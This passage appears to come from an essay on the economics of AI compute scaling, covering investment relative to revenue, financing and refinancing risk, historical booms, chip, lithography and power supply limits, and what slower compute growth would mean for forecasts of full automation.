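Suppose the industry earns $200 billion and investors expect revenue to triple every year, so they can justify $2.1 trillion of computers. A year later, revenue has risen by half to $300 billion, and they now expect it to grow 60% a year. The same calculation now justifies only $1.2 trillion. Although revenue has grown, an industry that built for the first forecast already owns more computers than it can use profitably.

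Estimates for 2026 give a multiple below ten. Exponential View estimates that the generative AI industry's revenue run-rate was around $110 billion at the start of the year and $175 billion in June. Lee and Greenbaum's baseline for AI capital spending in 2026 is $765 billion, about seven times the earlier revenue figure and 4.4 times the later one.

The answer from company accounts is similar. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, adds SpaceX's planned capex of up to $88 billion to that of the four hyperscalers, for a total of up to $828 billion, or 4.7 times June's run-rate. But the total includes a good deal of spending unrelated to AI. By Fitzgerald's figures, for instance, Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion capex in the third quarter, and cloud data centers also run ordinary business software.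 If a quarter of the $828 billion went to other things, the ratio would be about 3.5. The revenue figure also omits what the hyperscalers gain from using AI to sell more advertising.

So the real multiple was between three and seven. Edelman's rule of thumb was too high by a factor of up to three, but it was much closer than the alternative, which was too high by a factor of about sixty.

The multiple of current revenue that investors commit also seems to be falling. The four hyperscalers' capex rose 84% in the year to the third quarter, while OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue rose about 5.5-fold. Either investors had become more cautious than Edelman expected or suppliers couldn't build any faster. The shortage of compute in 2026 favors the second explanation.

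AI investment can't stay at ten times AI revenue indefinitely. The world invests about $30 trillion a year in total, so once AI revenue reached $3 trillion, that ratio would require all of it. Edelman accepts that at some point the money for another tenfold increase may not exist.

### Why spending rises in steps

An investor's estimate of the eventual market for AI could be anywhere from the size of a useful software business to most of the world's wages, but the revenue from last year's computers is known. It therefore makes sense for investors to spend some money, see what it brings in, and then decide about the next round. For the same reason, a forecast of investment in the 2030s should start with a forecast of revenue, which should be checked as results come in.

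Going in steps can also turn a bad bet into a good one. Suppose a $1 trillion build-out has a 50% chance of being worth $1.8 trillion and otherwise is worth nothing. The expected loss is $100 billion. But if the first $100 billion is enough to find out which it will be, investors spend the other $900 billion only when it pays. Their expected result is

−$100 billion + 0.5 × ($1,800 billion − $900 billion) = $350 billion

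This leaves out the cost of waiting for the first stage to finish, and Epoch AI argues that the wait grows with the size of the project. It estimates the time between planning and use as follows:

| Investment in compute | What takes longest | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data center | 1–2 years |
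| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Investors who want to see results before paying for the next step have to wait longer each time. Between late 2024 and late 2026, the cost of a leading system rose from $4–5 billion to about $31 billion, a rate of roughly tenfold every two and a half years. In the following timeline, which starts from $30 billion at the end of 2026, each tenfold increase takes a year longer than the one before.

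| Cost of a leading system | If every step takes 2.5 years | If each step takes a year longer | Yearly growth in cost on the slower path |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | Mid-2029 | Mid-2030 | 1.9 times |
| $3 trillion | End of 2031 | End of 2034 | 1.7 times |
| $30 trillion | Mid-2034 | Mid-2040 | 1.5 times |

The last row only illustrates the pattern, since one system would cost as much as the whole world now invests in a year. On the slower path, compute would still grow about 2.3-fold a year between 2030 and 2034 if price-performance improved at its usual rate. That is clearly slower than the 3.55-fold a year of Nesov's trend, but much faster than if spending stopped growing.

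Epoch AI gives inconsistent estimates of how much longer each step takes. Its main estimate is an extra year, but a caveat near the end of its article implies eight months and suggests that four is plausible. In the timeline above, the $3 trillion system would come at the end of 2033 with eight extra months per step, and at the end of 2032 with four.

Developers can also shorten the wait. Epoch AI notes that xAI built the first phase of its Colossus data center in 122 days, when a project of that size would usually take up to two years. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and can open one building while the rest of a site is still going up. Investors may also get better at predicting a new model's revenue, so they won't always have to wait for it to come in. Until late 2026, there was little sign of steps getting longer, since the record for computing power at one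 site was still doubling every seven months. The sites planned for 2028 fall behind that trend, as one would expect from Epoch AI's argument.

Slower steps give revenue more time to grow between them, but investors have to forecast further ahead. If they expect revenue to grow 60% a year and it grows 30%, it will be 27% below their forecast after eighteen months. After four and a half years, it will be 61% below, and they will have paid for the whole project.

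### How long investors will wait

Investors' patience is the longest delay between spending and return that they will tolerate. It's useful to split the delay in two. If *L* is the time it takes to build the computers, *W* is the further time until they earn enough to meet the profit condition, and *P* is investors' patience, then investors fund a project only if

*L* + *W* ≤ *P*

Suppose investors will wait four years for a project to become profitable. They will fund a data center that takes eighteen months to build and two more years to become profitable. They won't fund a project ten or a hundred times larger that takes four and a half years to build, even if it would eventually be just as profitable. Scaling can therefore stop because projects take too long to become profitable, even if neither the technology nor investors' opinion of it has changed.

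An investor's patience is different from the cost of capital. An investor who requires 10% a year wants $1.54 back after four and a half years for each dollar invested, and in theory would wait a century if the payment kept growing at that rate. The planner in GATE behaves this way. Real investors often give up sooner, because for several years they can't tell a project that will pay off late from one that never will. Fund managers may also lose their clients before the outcome is clear.

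Technology companies are asking investors to be very patient. Fitzgerald quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, saying that the cloud business could reach $1 trillion in revenue within five to ten years. Jassy conceded that it might be more convenient to spread the capital spending over 25 years, but said Amazon could fund the plan. Meta told investors that its AI system Muse is very expensive to run, but that it expects Muse to become profitable once costs fall more than tenfold and revenue has time to grow.

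A developer that depends on loans has less time. It often can't repay a loan in full when the loan comes due, so it refinances by taking out a new loan to repay the old one. Suppose a developer has $20 billion of revenue and expects to have $40 billion in a year, when it will owe $50 billion. Its lenders will lend up to 1.5 times its revenue.

| | Revenue on target | Revenue 20% below target |
|---|---|---|
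| Revenue | $40 billion | $32 billion |
| Most that lenders will lend | $60 billion | $48 billion |
| Existing debt | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| New money for computers | $10 billion | None; must repay $2 billion |

In the second column, revenue has grown by 60%, but the developer gets no money for its next system and has to find $2 billion just to keep the computers it has. This can happen even if its models are better than ever and customers are happy with them. If the developer cuts research in response, that may also reduce next year's revenue.

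### Railways and telecoms

British railway companies raised money in stages in the 1840s. Investors paid a small deposit for each share and owed the rest in instalments, which the company demanded as building went on. Railway share prices peaked in 1845 and fell by about two-thirds over the next five years. Shareholders owed their instalments even if they no longer wanted to invest, so construction spending kept rising until 1847, when it reached roughly 7% of British output. Spending then fell by more than two-thirds within about four years. Companies abandoned many of the lines that Parliament had approved, but trains kept running on the finished ones, many of which are still in use.

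American telecom companies spent a little over 1% of US output on their networks in 2000. Many of them believed that internet traffic was doubling about every hundred days, when it was doubling about once a year. Traffic that doubles every hundred days grows almost thirteenfold in a year, so a company that planned for that growth would have ended the year with about six times the capacity it needed. Telecom investment fell by about half over the next three years, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost 78% of its value. Many bankruptcies followed (Croucher 2026, *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*). Demand eventually caught up with the networks, but by then many of the companies that built them no longer existed.

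Both technologies kept improving and gaining users after investors stopped funding them. Traffic doubling every year would normally count as a huge success, but companies that had borrowed on the assumption of faster growth were still ruined. A multiple that depends on expected growth carries the same risk, because growth can be fast and still fall short of expectations.

The AI boom is between the two in size. The four hyperscalers' planned capex for 2026 is about 2.4% of US output, although they spend some of it abroad and some on things other than AI. The $1 trillion that Fitzgerald expects in 2027 would be 3.3%. If Americans put as large a share of output into AI as the British put into railways, they would spend $2.1 trillion a year. So there is a precedent for much higher spending than is planned for 2026, but not for anything like GATE's 20%.

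The railways also suggest that construction takes time to slow after investors lose confidence. Railway spending peaked two years after share prices did. The hyperscalers' $3 trillion of commitments could similarly delay a slowdown in construction.

Chips are a worse asset in a bust than rails or fiber-optic cable because they lose value faster. Someone who bought a bankrupt fiber network cheaply in 2002 could wait several years for customers. At 30% depreciation a year, the rate used in GATE, chips keep only 17% of their value after five years. If servers and networking equipment make up 65% of spending, as at Alphabet, and the rest goes to data centers that lose value evenly over 20 years, $100 of spending would be worth about $37 after five years. The servers and networking equipment would account for $11 of that.

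Delays therefore hurt investors most once the chips are running. A year's delay during a data center's construction, before the chips arrive, costs investors the return on the money they have spent so far, perhaps 10%. A year without enough customers after it opens costs them the same 10% on a larger sum, plus 30% of the chips' value. Demand that arrives five years late can't make the original investment pay off.

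A glut of AI chips probably wouldn't last as long as the telecom industry's glut of fiber-optic cable. Telecom companies had little reason to lay more fiber while so much of it sat unused. After an AI bust, newer chips would soon be cheaper to run than the old ones, which would give buyers with money a reason to order again. A bust might therefore delay compute scaling by several years without ending it.

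### The sell-offs of autumn 2026

Investors had several chances to show their patience between October and December 2026. Amazon's shares fell on October 29 after it reported its results. Herrera (2026), in *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*, blames AI spending, while Wheatley (2026), in *Despite cloud boom, Amazon's stock falls on disappointing earnings and revenue miss*, blames the results themselves. Larger falls followed across the market:

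| Date | Fall in the Nasdaq | Main reasons reported |
|---|---|---|
| October 30 | 2.9% | AI spending and negative cash flow; a weak forecast from Intel |
| November 5 | 5.2% by midday | Election results that could slow data center construction |
| November 16–20 | 10% | High valuations, rising interest rates, trouble at Nvidia |
| December 4 | 2.4% | OpenAI's revenue; Nvidia's late quarterly report |

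October 30 is the clearest case of shareholders punishing AI spending. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Nasdaq 100 companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value that day, partly because four of the five biggest spenders had used more cash than they brought in.

The fall on November 5 had almost the opposite cause. Voters had just backed candidates and ballot measures that sought to limit data centers, and investors worried that companies would build too few. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Nvidia was down 8% and AMD about 14%, against 2.8% for Microsoft and 3.4% for Meta. Chip sellers had more to lose from a slowdown than chip buyers. Dan Ives, an analyst usually optimistic about technology shares, still expected capex to exceed $1 trillion in 2027, but now thought its growth would peak that year instead of in 2028 or 2029.

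Lenders were also nervous. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). This is a more serious sign than a fall in share prices because CoreWeave depends on loans.

In the week of November 16, Nvidia reported that its quarterly revenue had more than doubled in a year, to $115.8 billion, but its shares fell 23%. Its chief executive had resigned over a personal scandal, so the share drop is weak evidence about AI. But Croucher argues that one company's crisis can't explain the whole index's 10% fall, and puts more weight on the end of cheap money. Nvidia has since said that it will be "disciplined and selective" about supporting its customers' data centers. If it lends and guarantees less, developers with weak credit will find it harder to refinance.

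Anthropic went public that same week in the largest initial public offering ever. A month earlier, lenders had agreed to the $63 billion deal for its chips. Many investors were therefore still willing to pay for AI computers, but they were becoming more selective about which companies they backed.

The market recovered part of its losses. Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) describes buyers returning on November 27, although the Nasdaq was still heading for its worst November since 2008. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) reports further gains on December 1. Bargain hunting after a steep fall does little to reward companies for their spending. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reports that another drop had wiped out the week's gains by December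 4.

That last drop came with the kind of missed target that can stop refinancing. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to media reports cited in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). This was nearly 20% below the company's internal fourth-quarter target, which must have been a little over $60 billion. Anthropic's run-rate rose by about $10 billion in October alone, so customers as a whole were still increasing their spending on AI, but Anthropic's revenue doesn't help OpenAI's lenders. Shares in Oracle, which owns the chips that OpenAI uses at Abilene, fell to their lowest level in more than three years.

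## Whether more money would bring more chips and power

Even investors willing to wait indefinitely for returns can buy only as many chips as factories make. Suppose buyers raise their spending from $100 to $150 in a year, but factories can deliver only 20% more chips. The price per chip then rises by 25% (1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25). Of the extra $50, $20 pays for the additional chips at the old price, and $30 goes to suppliers as additional profit.

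AI companies have partly avoided this so far, because phone and computer makers were using most of the world's best chip factories and AI companies could outbid them.

### A rising share of the factories

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips and also makes smartphone processors. If AI chips use a tenth of its advanced manufacturing capacity one year and a fifth the next, AI chip production doubles without a new factory. After two more doublings, AI chips use 80% of that capacity, and from then on their production can grow only about as fast as the industry builds factories.

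Benjamin Todd thinks this point is near. In his 80,000 Hours guide *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, updated in October 2026, he puts AI chips at around half of the most advanced production capacity, which leaves room for one more doubling. Epoch AI's figure for 2025 is much lower. It estimated that the four largest designers of AI chips used about 12% of the world's production of advanced logic, the part of a chip that does the calculating.

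The true share for 2026 is probably in between. The chip analyst Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview that one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 61,000 advanced logic wafers, the silicon discs on which factories print chips. The $765 billion that Lee and Greenbaum expect companies to spend in 2026 would buy about 17 gigawatts, which would take about a million wafers. That is a little under a third of Epoch AI's count of the 2025 supply, 3.2–3.5 million wafers. Todd's estimate of half may cover only the newest production lines.

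The gap makes less than a year's difference to when AI would need every wafer. AI chip sales, measured in computing power, have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If computing power per wafer grows 1.3-fold a year, keeping up that pace takes 1.9 times as many wafers each year. If total wafer production grows 20% a year, AI's share rises 1.6-fold annually. That share would reach 100% in spring 2028 if it starts from half in October 2026, or in early 2029 if it starts from 30% in mid-2026. Growth would slow before either date because phones will still need wafers. Patel already sees little capacity left to take from phones and personal computers.

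The same designers already used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025, and over 90% of the advanced packaging that joins memory and logic together. That left AI little room to take a larger share of either, so additional supply had to come mostly from new production lines.

### Todd's estimate

Todd expects the limit to move down the supply chain to the machines inside the factories. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines print the finest patterns on a wafer, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. He thinks it possible that even a fully stretched ASML could build only enough machines for world chip production to grow 20% a year from 2029. If chips also improve by 30% a year, compute grows by a factor of

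1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56

a year, which Todd rounds to 50%. Nesov's critic got the same 1.56 with the two numbers the other way round, so the agreement is partly luck.

Todd bases the 20% on Patel, who calculates how many EUV machines it takes to produce a gigawatt of Rubin chips a year. A gigawatt requires 55,000 main logic wafers, each of which passes through an EUV machine about 20 times, or 1.1 million passes altogether. Memory and the remaining logic bring the total to roughly 2 million. A machine that handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time makes about 590,000 passes a year, so a gigawatt a year takes about three and a half machines.

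In March, Patel thought there were 250–300 of these machines in the world. He expected ASML to build about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade. The total would then grow by about 20% a year, to around 700.

The expansion ASML is now considering would let it reach Patel's end-of-decade rate about two years early. In July, ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at around 65 standard (low-NA) machines. It planned to add 30% in 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* translates this into 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028.

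Chip production depends on all the machines in use, which grow more slowly than ASML's yearly output. Starting from 275 machines and assuming that none retire:

| Year | Machines built | In use at year-end | Growth in machines in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 65 | 340 | 24% |
| 2027 | 85 | 425 | 25% |
| 2028 | 110 | 535 | 26% |
| 2030, if output stays at 110 | 110 | 755 | 17% |
| 2030, if output keeps rising 30% a year | 186 | 864 | 27% |

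Todd's 20% is therefore roughly what would happen if ASML stopped expanding after 2028, which it does not plan to do. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that ASML's planned supply for 2027 and 2028 will fall short of demand, that the company wants to expand beyond the 30% increase for 2028, and that some customers are interested in ordering for 2029 and 2030. If output keeps rising 30% a year, the number of machines will grow about 27% a year and compute will grow 1.65-fold a year.

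Faster machines would also help increase chip production. Patel ignored improvements in speed to keep the calculation simple, but ASML's newer machines process more wafers an hour, and the company sells upgrades for old ones.

TSMC's plans support counting the standard machines, because it won't use ASML's more expensive High-NA type before 2030, according to Particle.news' *TSMC Lays Out 2026–2029 Chip Roadmap, Delays High-NA EUV*. But the same roadmap casts some doubt on the other part of Todd's estimate, the 30% a year from better chips. TSMC's A13 process, due in 2029, makes a circuit only about 6% smaller than the A14 process does.

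The 30% matches the long-run trend in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), where performance per dollar doubles every two and a half years. But when machines are the limit, the relevant measure is computing power per wafer. If Nvidia halved its prices, performance per dollar would double without any increase in total computing power. Some of the past improvement also came from calculating with less precise numbers, and Epoch AI finds little or no room to reduce precision further. If chips improve by 20% a year and machines grow by 27%, compute grows 1.52-fold, which cancels the gain from ASML's expansion.

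A single developer can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. At those rates, a developer with a tenth of the world's AI compute would have all of it after eight years. If the world's stock grew only 1.56-fold a year, the developer would reach that limit after two and a half years.

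### How much money the machines could absorb

The lithography limit binds only if buyers have enough money to reach it. Suppose that all existing machines go on serving their present customers, every new machine makes AI chips from the year after ASML builds it, and a gigawatt costs $45 billion:

| Year | New machines at work | AI capacity the industry could build that year | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
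| 2026 | – | 17 gigawatts | $0.8 trillion |
| 2027 | 65 | 36 gigawatts | $1.6 trillion |
| 2028 | 85 | 60 gigawatts | $2.7 trillion |
| 2029 | 110 | 91 gigawatts | $4.1 trillion |

Lee and Greenbaum don't expect spending to reach $1.6 trillion until 2031, but by Patel's arithmetic, ASML's machines could support that much in 2027. Even if AI got only half of the new machines, they would support $2.4 trillion of spending in 2029.

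These are upper limits, because a lithography machine also needs a finished factory around it, and the chips it prints need enough memory and packaging. Patel's estimate of three and a half machines per gigawatt is also for only one type of chip. But it would have to be badly wrong for lithography to limit the spending that Wall Street expects. Patel calls ASML the main constraint by 2028 or 2029 because he is considering much larger plans, such as the 52 gigawatts a year that Sam Altman wants for OpenAI by 2030, which would cost about $2.3 trillion a year.

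On current forecasts, a shortage of money would stop the growth in AI building before a shortage of lithography machines did. If AI revenue grew fast enough to pay for several trillion dollars of building a year, lithography would be the first limit. Chipmakers want more machines than ASML plans to build, so they may expect more AI spending than Lee and Greenbaum do, though some of those machines will make chips for other uses.

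### Electricity

Todd estimates that AI chips will use 4% or more of US electricity by 2028 if their sales merely stay at the current level. Another tenfold increase by 2030 would take that to 40% or more. Todd also cites other forecasts for 2028, including one by RAND of 117 gigawatts, or 8.4% of US generating capacity, and several of 3.5–5%.

Nobody has the money to build enough AI computers to use 40% of US power capacity. On RAND's figures, the United States will have roughly 1,390 gigawatts of capacity in 2028. Going from 4% to 40% of that would mean adding 500 gigawatts of AI computers, which would cost over $22 trillion at $45 billion per gigawatt. Bain expects companies to add nearly 150 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. If they built all of that in the United States, it would need 11% of the country's capacity. The data centers' share of the electricity generated would be higher, since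 they run around the clock and many power plants don't.

AI's demand for power has followed spending closely. Epoch AI finds that chips have become more energy-efficient at about the same rate as they have become cheaper per calculation, so a dollar of AI chips uses about as much power as it did years ago. The new power capacity needed each year therefore roughly doubles if annual spending on chips doubles, and levels off if spending does.

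Developers can outbid almost anyone for electricity. A site drawing one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $1.3 billion at 15 cents each. Todd thinks AI companies could pay two or three times the normal price. In the earlier example of a $50 billion site, tripling the price would add $2.6 billion a year to costs and raise break-even revenue from $25 billion to $27.6 billion, or about 10%. Leaving the finished site without power for a year would cost far more, because it would lose $10 billion in depreciation alone and investors would miss their $5 billion return for that year.

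A company in that position will readily pay for gas turbines, batteries or another customer's grid connection. But paying more won't by itself produce trained electricians or secure planning permission. Todd mentions regulation and shortages of skilled labor as possible limits, and the ballot measures of November 2026 showed that local opposition can also be a limit. These obstacles could delay individual sites by years, even though the country as a whole could supply the power.

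### What scarcity does to prices

Memory is an example of spending growing faster than supply. Epoch AI calls high-bandwidth memory perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chip production in late 2025. It also reports that memory rose from 52% of AI chip designers' component spending in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Part of the increase may be due to chips carrying more memory, but the shortage soon spread to every kind of memory.

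Metodiev (2026), a June conference presentation, includes a forecast that worldwide sales of DRAM, the working memory of computers, will rise 288% in 2026 to $591 billion. That implies sales of about $152 billion in 2025. The presentation links the growth in memory sales to rising prices. If the volume of memory grew 25%, for example, the average price would have to triple. Of the extra $439 billion, $38 billion would pay for more memory at the old price and about $400 billion would go to higher prices.

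AI chips are more profitable than most other chips made on the same production lines (Fortune, 2026), so chipmakers favor them when capacity is short. Epoch AI found that demand for AI chips raised memory prices for makers of phones, cars and game consoles in 2025.

Suppliers differ in how much they take advantage of this. Patel says that Nvidia and the memory makers take high margins, but that ASML has never raised its prices by more than its machines improved. Three and a half EUV machines cost about $1.2 billion, and each year, for perhaps a decade, they make enough chips for a $50 billion data center. If ASML doubled its price, the cost per gigawatt would hardly change.

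High prices waste less of the industry's money if suppliers use the profit to expand. They also leave room for prices to fall later. Metodiev forecasts that DRAM revenue will peak at $983 billion in 2028 and then decline slightly each year through 2031. Production could still rise during that decline if prices fell faster than revenue. A buyer whose budget had stopped growing would then get much more memory for the same money, similar to the one-time gain from thinner Nvidia margins.

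### Would trillions in revenue build the factories?

Despite his own estimate, Todd argues that trillions of dollars of AI revenue would give the world a strong reason to overcome these limits. He notes that TSMC made only $150 billion of capital investments over the last five years. Doubling that rate would cost another $30 billion a year, or about 4% of what companies are spending on AI infrastructure in 2026.

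How quickly more money adds capacity depends on what has to be built. Packaging was the first major bottleneck, from late 2024 to early 2025, according to Epoch AI. TSMC responded by raising its packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. Patel says that packaging, power and data centers are relatively simple to expand, and that Amazon has built data centers in as little as eight months. He estimates that a chip factory takes two to three years to build, and Epoch AI says a new advanced one can take up to five.

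Production of lithography machines is even harder to expand. ASML plans to raise output by about 70% in two years, which is fast for such a product. Each machine has around 18 extremely precise mirrors from the German company Zeiss, and Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people there make them. ASML assembles each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies the pieces to the customer, then puts it back together and tests it again, which takes many months. More money can pay for training more mirror makers, but the results come years later. ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven only in September 2026.

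Chipmakers also have to judge whether the demand will last. A developer that buys AI chips in 2028 needs customers until about 2033. In 2030, TSMC will still be using machines from around 2020, so a factory that opens in 2029 may need orders until nearly 2040 to be worthwhile. If AI spending collapses in 2031, the developer loses a few years of income from its chips, while the factory's owner loses most of the income it expected.

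Past busts have made chipmakers wary of expanding. In November 2025, van Gerven found that they were raising capital spending only modestly while AI spending soared. According to Patel, Nvidia plans for slightly fewer chips than AI developers need, and its suppliers and their suppliers each plan for fewer again, in some cases for only half. Memory makers have another reason to hold back, because only three companies make most high-bandwidth memory and a shortage is very profitable for all of them.

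Buyers can take on some of the risk by ordering years ahead and promising to pay whether or not they still need the chips. Alphabet's $924 billion of purchase commitments and Anthropic's take-or-pay contracts work in a similar way. Such orders make it easier for a chipmaker to justify a new factory. But like Broadcom's backstops, these promises would be worth least in a bust, when chipmakers would especially need them.

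ASML's change of plan is the best evidence for Todd's reply. Between March and October 2026, ASML adopted the production rate that Patel had expected by 2030 as its target for 2028, and then came to consider that target too low. Suppliers do respond to demand they believe in, but they respond late, so a sudden increase in AI revenue in, say, 2030 would mostly raise prices for the first two or three years before it brought many more chips.

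### What chip sales show about finance

Epoch AI estimated in its *Data Insights* in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown about 2.5-fold a year. In 2023, it grew roughly sixfold from a low level of sales, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Spending on chips was rising quickly while the growth rate fell, so the fall does not seem to mark the start of a financial slowdown. By UBS's figures, worldwide AI capex grew 1.88-fold from 2024 to 2025. Multiplying this by the usual 1.32-fold improvement in performance per dollar gives 2.5, the same as Epoch AI's growth rate for computing power.

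This match doesn't show what held growth to 2.5-fold, because sales would look the same whether buyers had run out of money or factories had run out of chips. Prices help distinguish the two, since chips pile up and suppliers cut prices when buyers lack money. In 2025 and 2026, memory prices soared, old chips still rented at high prices and ASML couldn't meet its orders, so a supply shortage is the much better explanation for this period. Finance may still have contributed indirectly, since suppliers who doubted that AI companies could keep paying had less reason to expand in 2023 and 2024.

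There are some signs that growth slowed further after 2024, but Epoch AI says these are not statistically significant. They may only reflect a lull between generations of chips, because Nvidia had recorded no sales of Rubin by the end of July. Growth can also be uneven from quarter to quarter. The total computing power of the Google TPUs that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, partly because Broadcom moved to a more powerful model.

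A slowdown caused by limited spending would come with falling prices. SemiAnalysis forecasts a slowdown and falling prices after 2027. If that happens, factories will have caught up with what buyers are willing or able to pay for, and money will again limit compute.

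## What slower compute growth would mean for forecasts of full automation

How much a slowdown in compute would delay full automation depends on how much more compute AI needs. If it needs *N* times as much as today, and compute grows by a factor of *g* a year, the formula behind Nesov's date of 2050 gives the wait in years:

*t* = ln *N* / ln *g*

### From growth rates to dates

Suppose full automation needs training runs with 1,000 times the compute of today's. If compute grows by a factor of 3.5 a year, about the pace Nesov found for 2022–2026, runs of that size will arrive in 5.5 years. If it grows by a factor of 1.5 a year, Todd's estimate for the period after 2029, they will arrive in 17 years. If spending stays flat and only price-performance improves, by a factor of 1.4 a year, they will arrive in 20.5 years.

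| Growth in compute per year | Years to grow 100-fold | Years to grow 1,000-fold | Years to grow 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 3.7 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 2.6 times | 4.8 | 7.2 | 9.6 |
| 1.5 times | 11.4 | 17.0 | 22.7 |
| 1.4 times | 13.7 | 20.5 | 27.4 |

The growth rate of 2.6 comes from METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa that assumes this rate until 2029. METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do.

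Nobody knows how much more compute full automation would require. For comparison, Sevilla and Edelman put the compute gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4 at roughly 10,000-fold. In 2025 they expected a training run 1,000 times larger than any so far by 2030, and thought it would produce agents that might write all the code while engineers still decided what to build. That suggests full automation would require more than a 1,000-fold increase. But they also expected AI to have largely solved just one famous problem in mathematics or physics by 2030, and Todd reports that AI solved hundreds of important mathematical problems in October 2026 alone. Because a proof is much easier to check than most office work, this is stronger evidence about progress in mathematics than about the compute needed for full automation.

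Compute also won't slow down immediately. Suppose it grows 3.5 times a year until the end of 2029, which is generous given the sites planned for 2028, and slows after that. Counting from the end of 2026:

| Compute needed | No slowdown | 1.5 times a year from 2030 | 1.4 times a year from 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times today's | Autumn 2030 | Early 2032 | Mid-2032 |
| 1,000 times | Mid-2032 | Autumn 2037 | Spring 2039 |
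| 10,000 times | Spring 2034 | Mid-2043 | Early 2046 |

The slowdown delays full automation by less than two years in the top row and by nine to twelve years in the bottom row. If full automation requires less than about 43 times today's compute, it arrives before 2030 and the slowdown makes no difference.

Erdil's comparison with human brains concerns running AI rather than training it. By his figures, matching all human brains takes about 10²⁵ calculations per second, and Nvidia's data center chips could do 4 × 10²¹ at the end of 2024, about 2,500 times less. If the chips' total capacity grew 2.6 times a year, it would reach that level in early 2033. If growth slowed to 1.5 times a year from 2030, it would do so in mid-2037.

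Erdil's own date is later because his forecast puts compute at 10²⁶ calculations per second in about 2045. To reach that level, compute has to grow by a factor of only 1.65 a year from the end of 2024, so his forecast already assumes a severe slowdown.

### Adding better algorithms

Better algorithms add to effective compute just as extra chips do, and Todd puts the improvement at about 3 times a year. If algorithms improve by a factor of *a* a year, the wait becomes

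*t* = ln *N* / (ln *g* + ln *a*)

This makes all the dates earlier, but the effect of a slowdown depends on whether algorithms keep improving when compute doesn't. For a 1,000-fold requirement, measured with today's algorithms:

| Growth in compute per year | Years from compute alone | Years if algorithms still improve 3 times a year | Years if algorithms slow in proportion to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
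| 3.5 times | 5.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 1.5 times | 17.0 | 4.6 | 9.1 |
| 1.4 times | 20.5 | 4.8 | 10.9 |

Raising the requirement tenfold increases every figure by a third, and lowering it tenfold reduces them by a third. The worst slowdown in the table delays full automation by less than two years if algorithmic progress continues unaffected, but by eight years if it slows along with compute.

Researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, which use the same chips as training. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what follows if experiments are the only bottleneck. They assume that algorithmic efficiency *A* improves according to

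d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

where *E* is the compute spent on experiments. A positive *β* means that ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. In the long run, the growth rate of *A* settles at *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of *E*. If compute doubles half as often, algorithmic efficiency does too.

They applied this to AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long those tasks take a person. Using OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, they found that AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long software tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay was seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown.

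As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each developer had used the same algorithms for every model in its family. The time horizon rose with training compute along roughly the same line in both families, though it leveled off somewhat for the largest models. The researchers don't consider this result decisive.

A more recent problem for their theory is that time horizons started growing faster without a matching acceleration in compute. According to Todd, they doubled every seven months before 2024 and have doubled every four months since. He attributes the change to reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Reinforcement learning used a tiny share of training compute in 2024 but now uses most of it, so it can now grow only as fast as total training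 compute. The theory could therefore fit better in the 2030s than it has since 2024.

The faster trend has also brought forward the forecast dates of some milestones. In September 2026, AI could do three-hour tasks at 80% reliability. If the length of these tasks keeps doubling every four months, AI will be able to do month-long tasks at the same reliability in 2028, before compute growth is likely to slow much.

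Todd's own estimate of the slowdown lies between the extremes. He thinks when compute grows only 50% a year, progress that used to take two years will take three to five. If growth in the number of researchers also slows dramatically, it will take five to seven years.

### Why progress would slow later than compute

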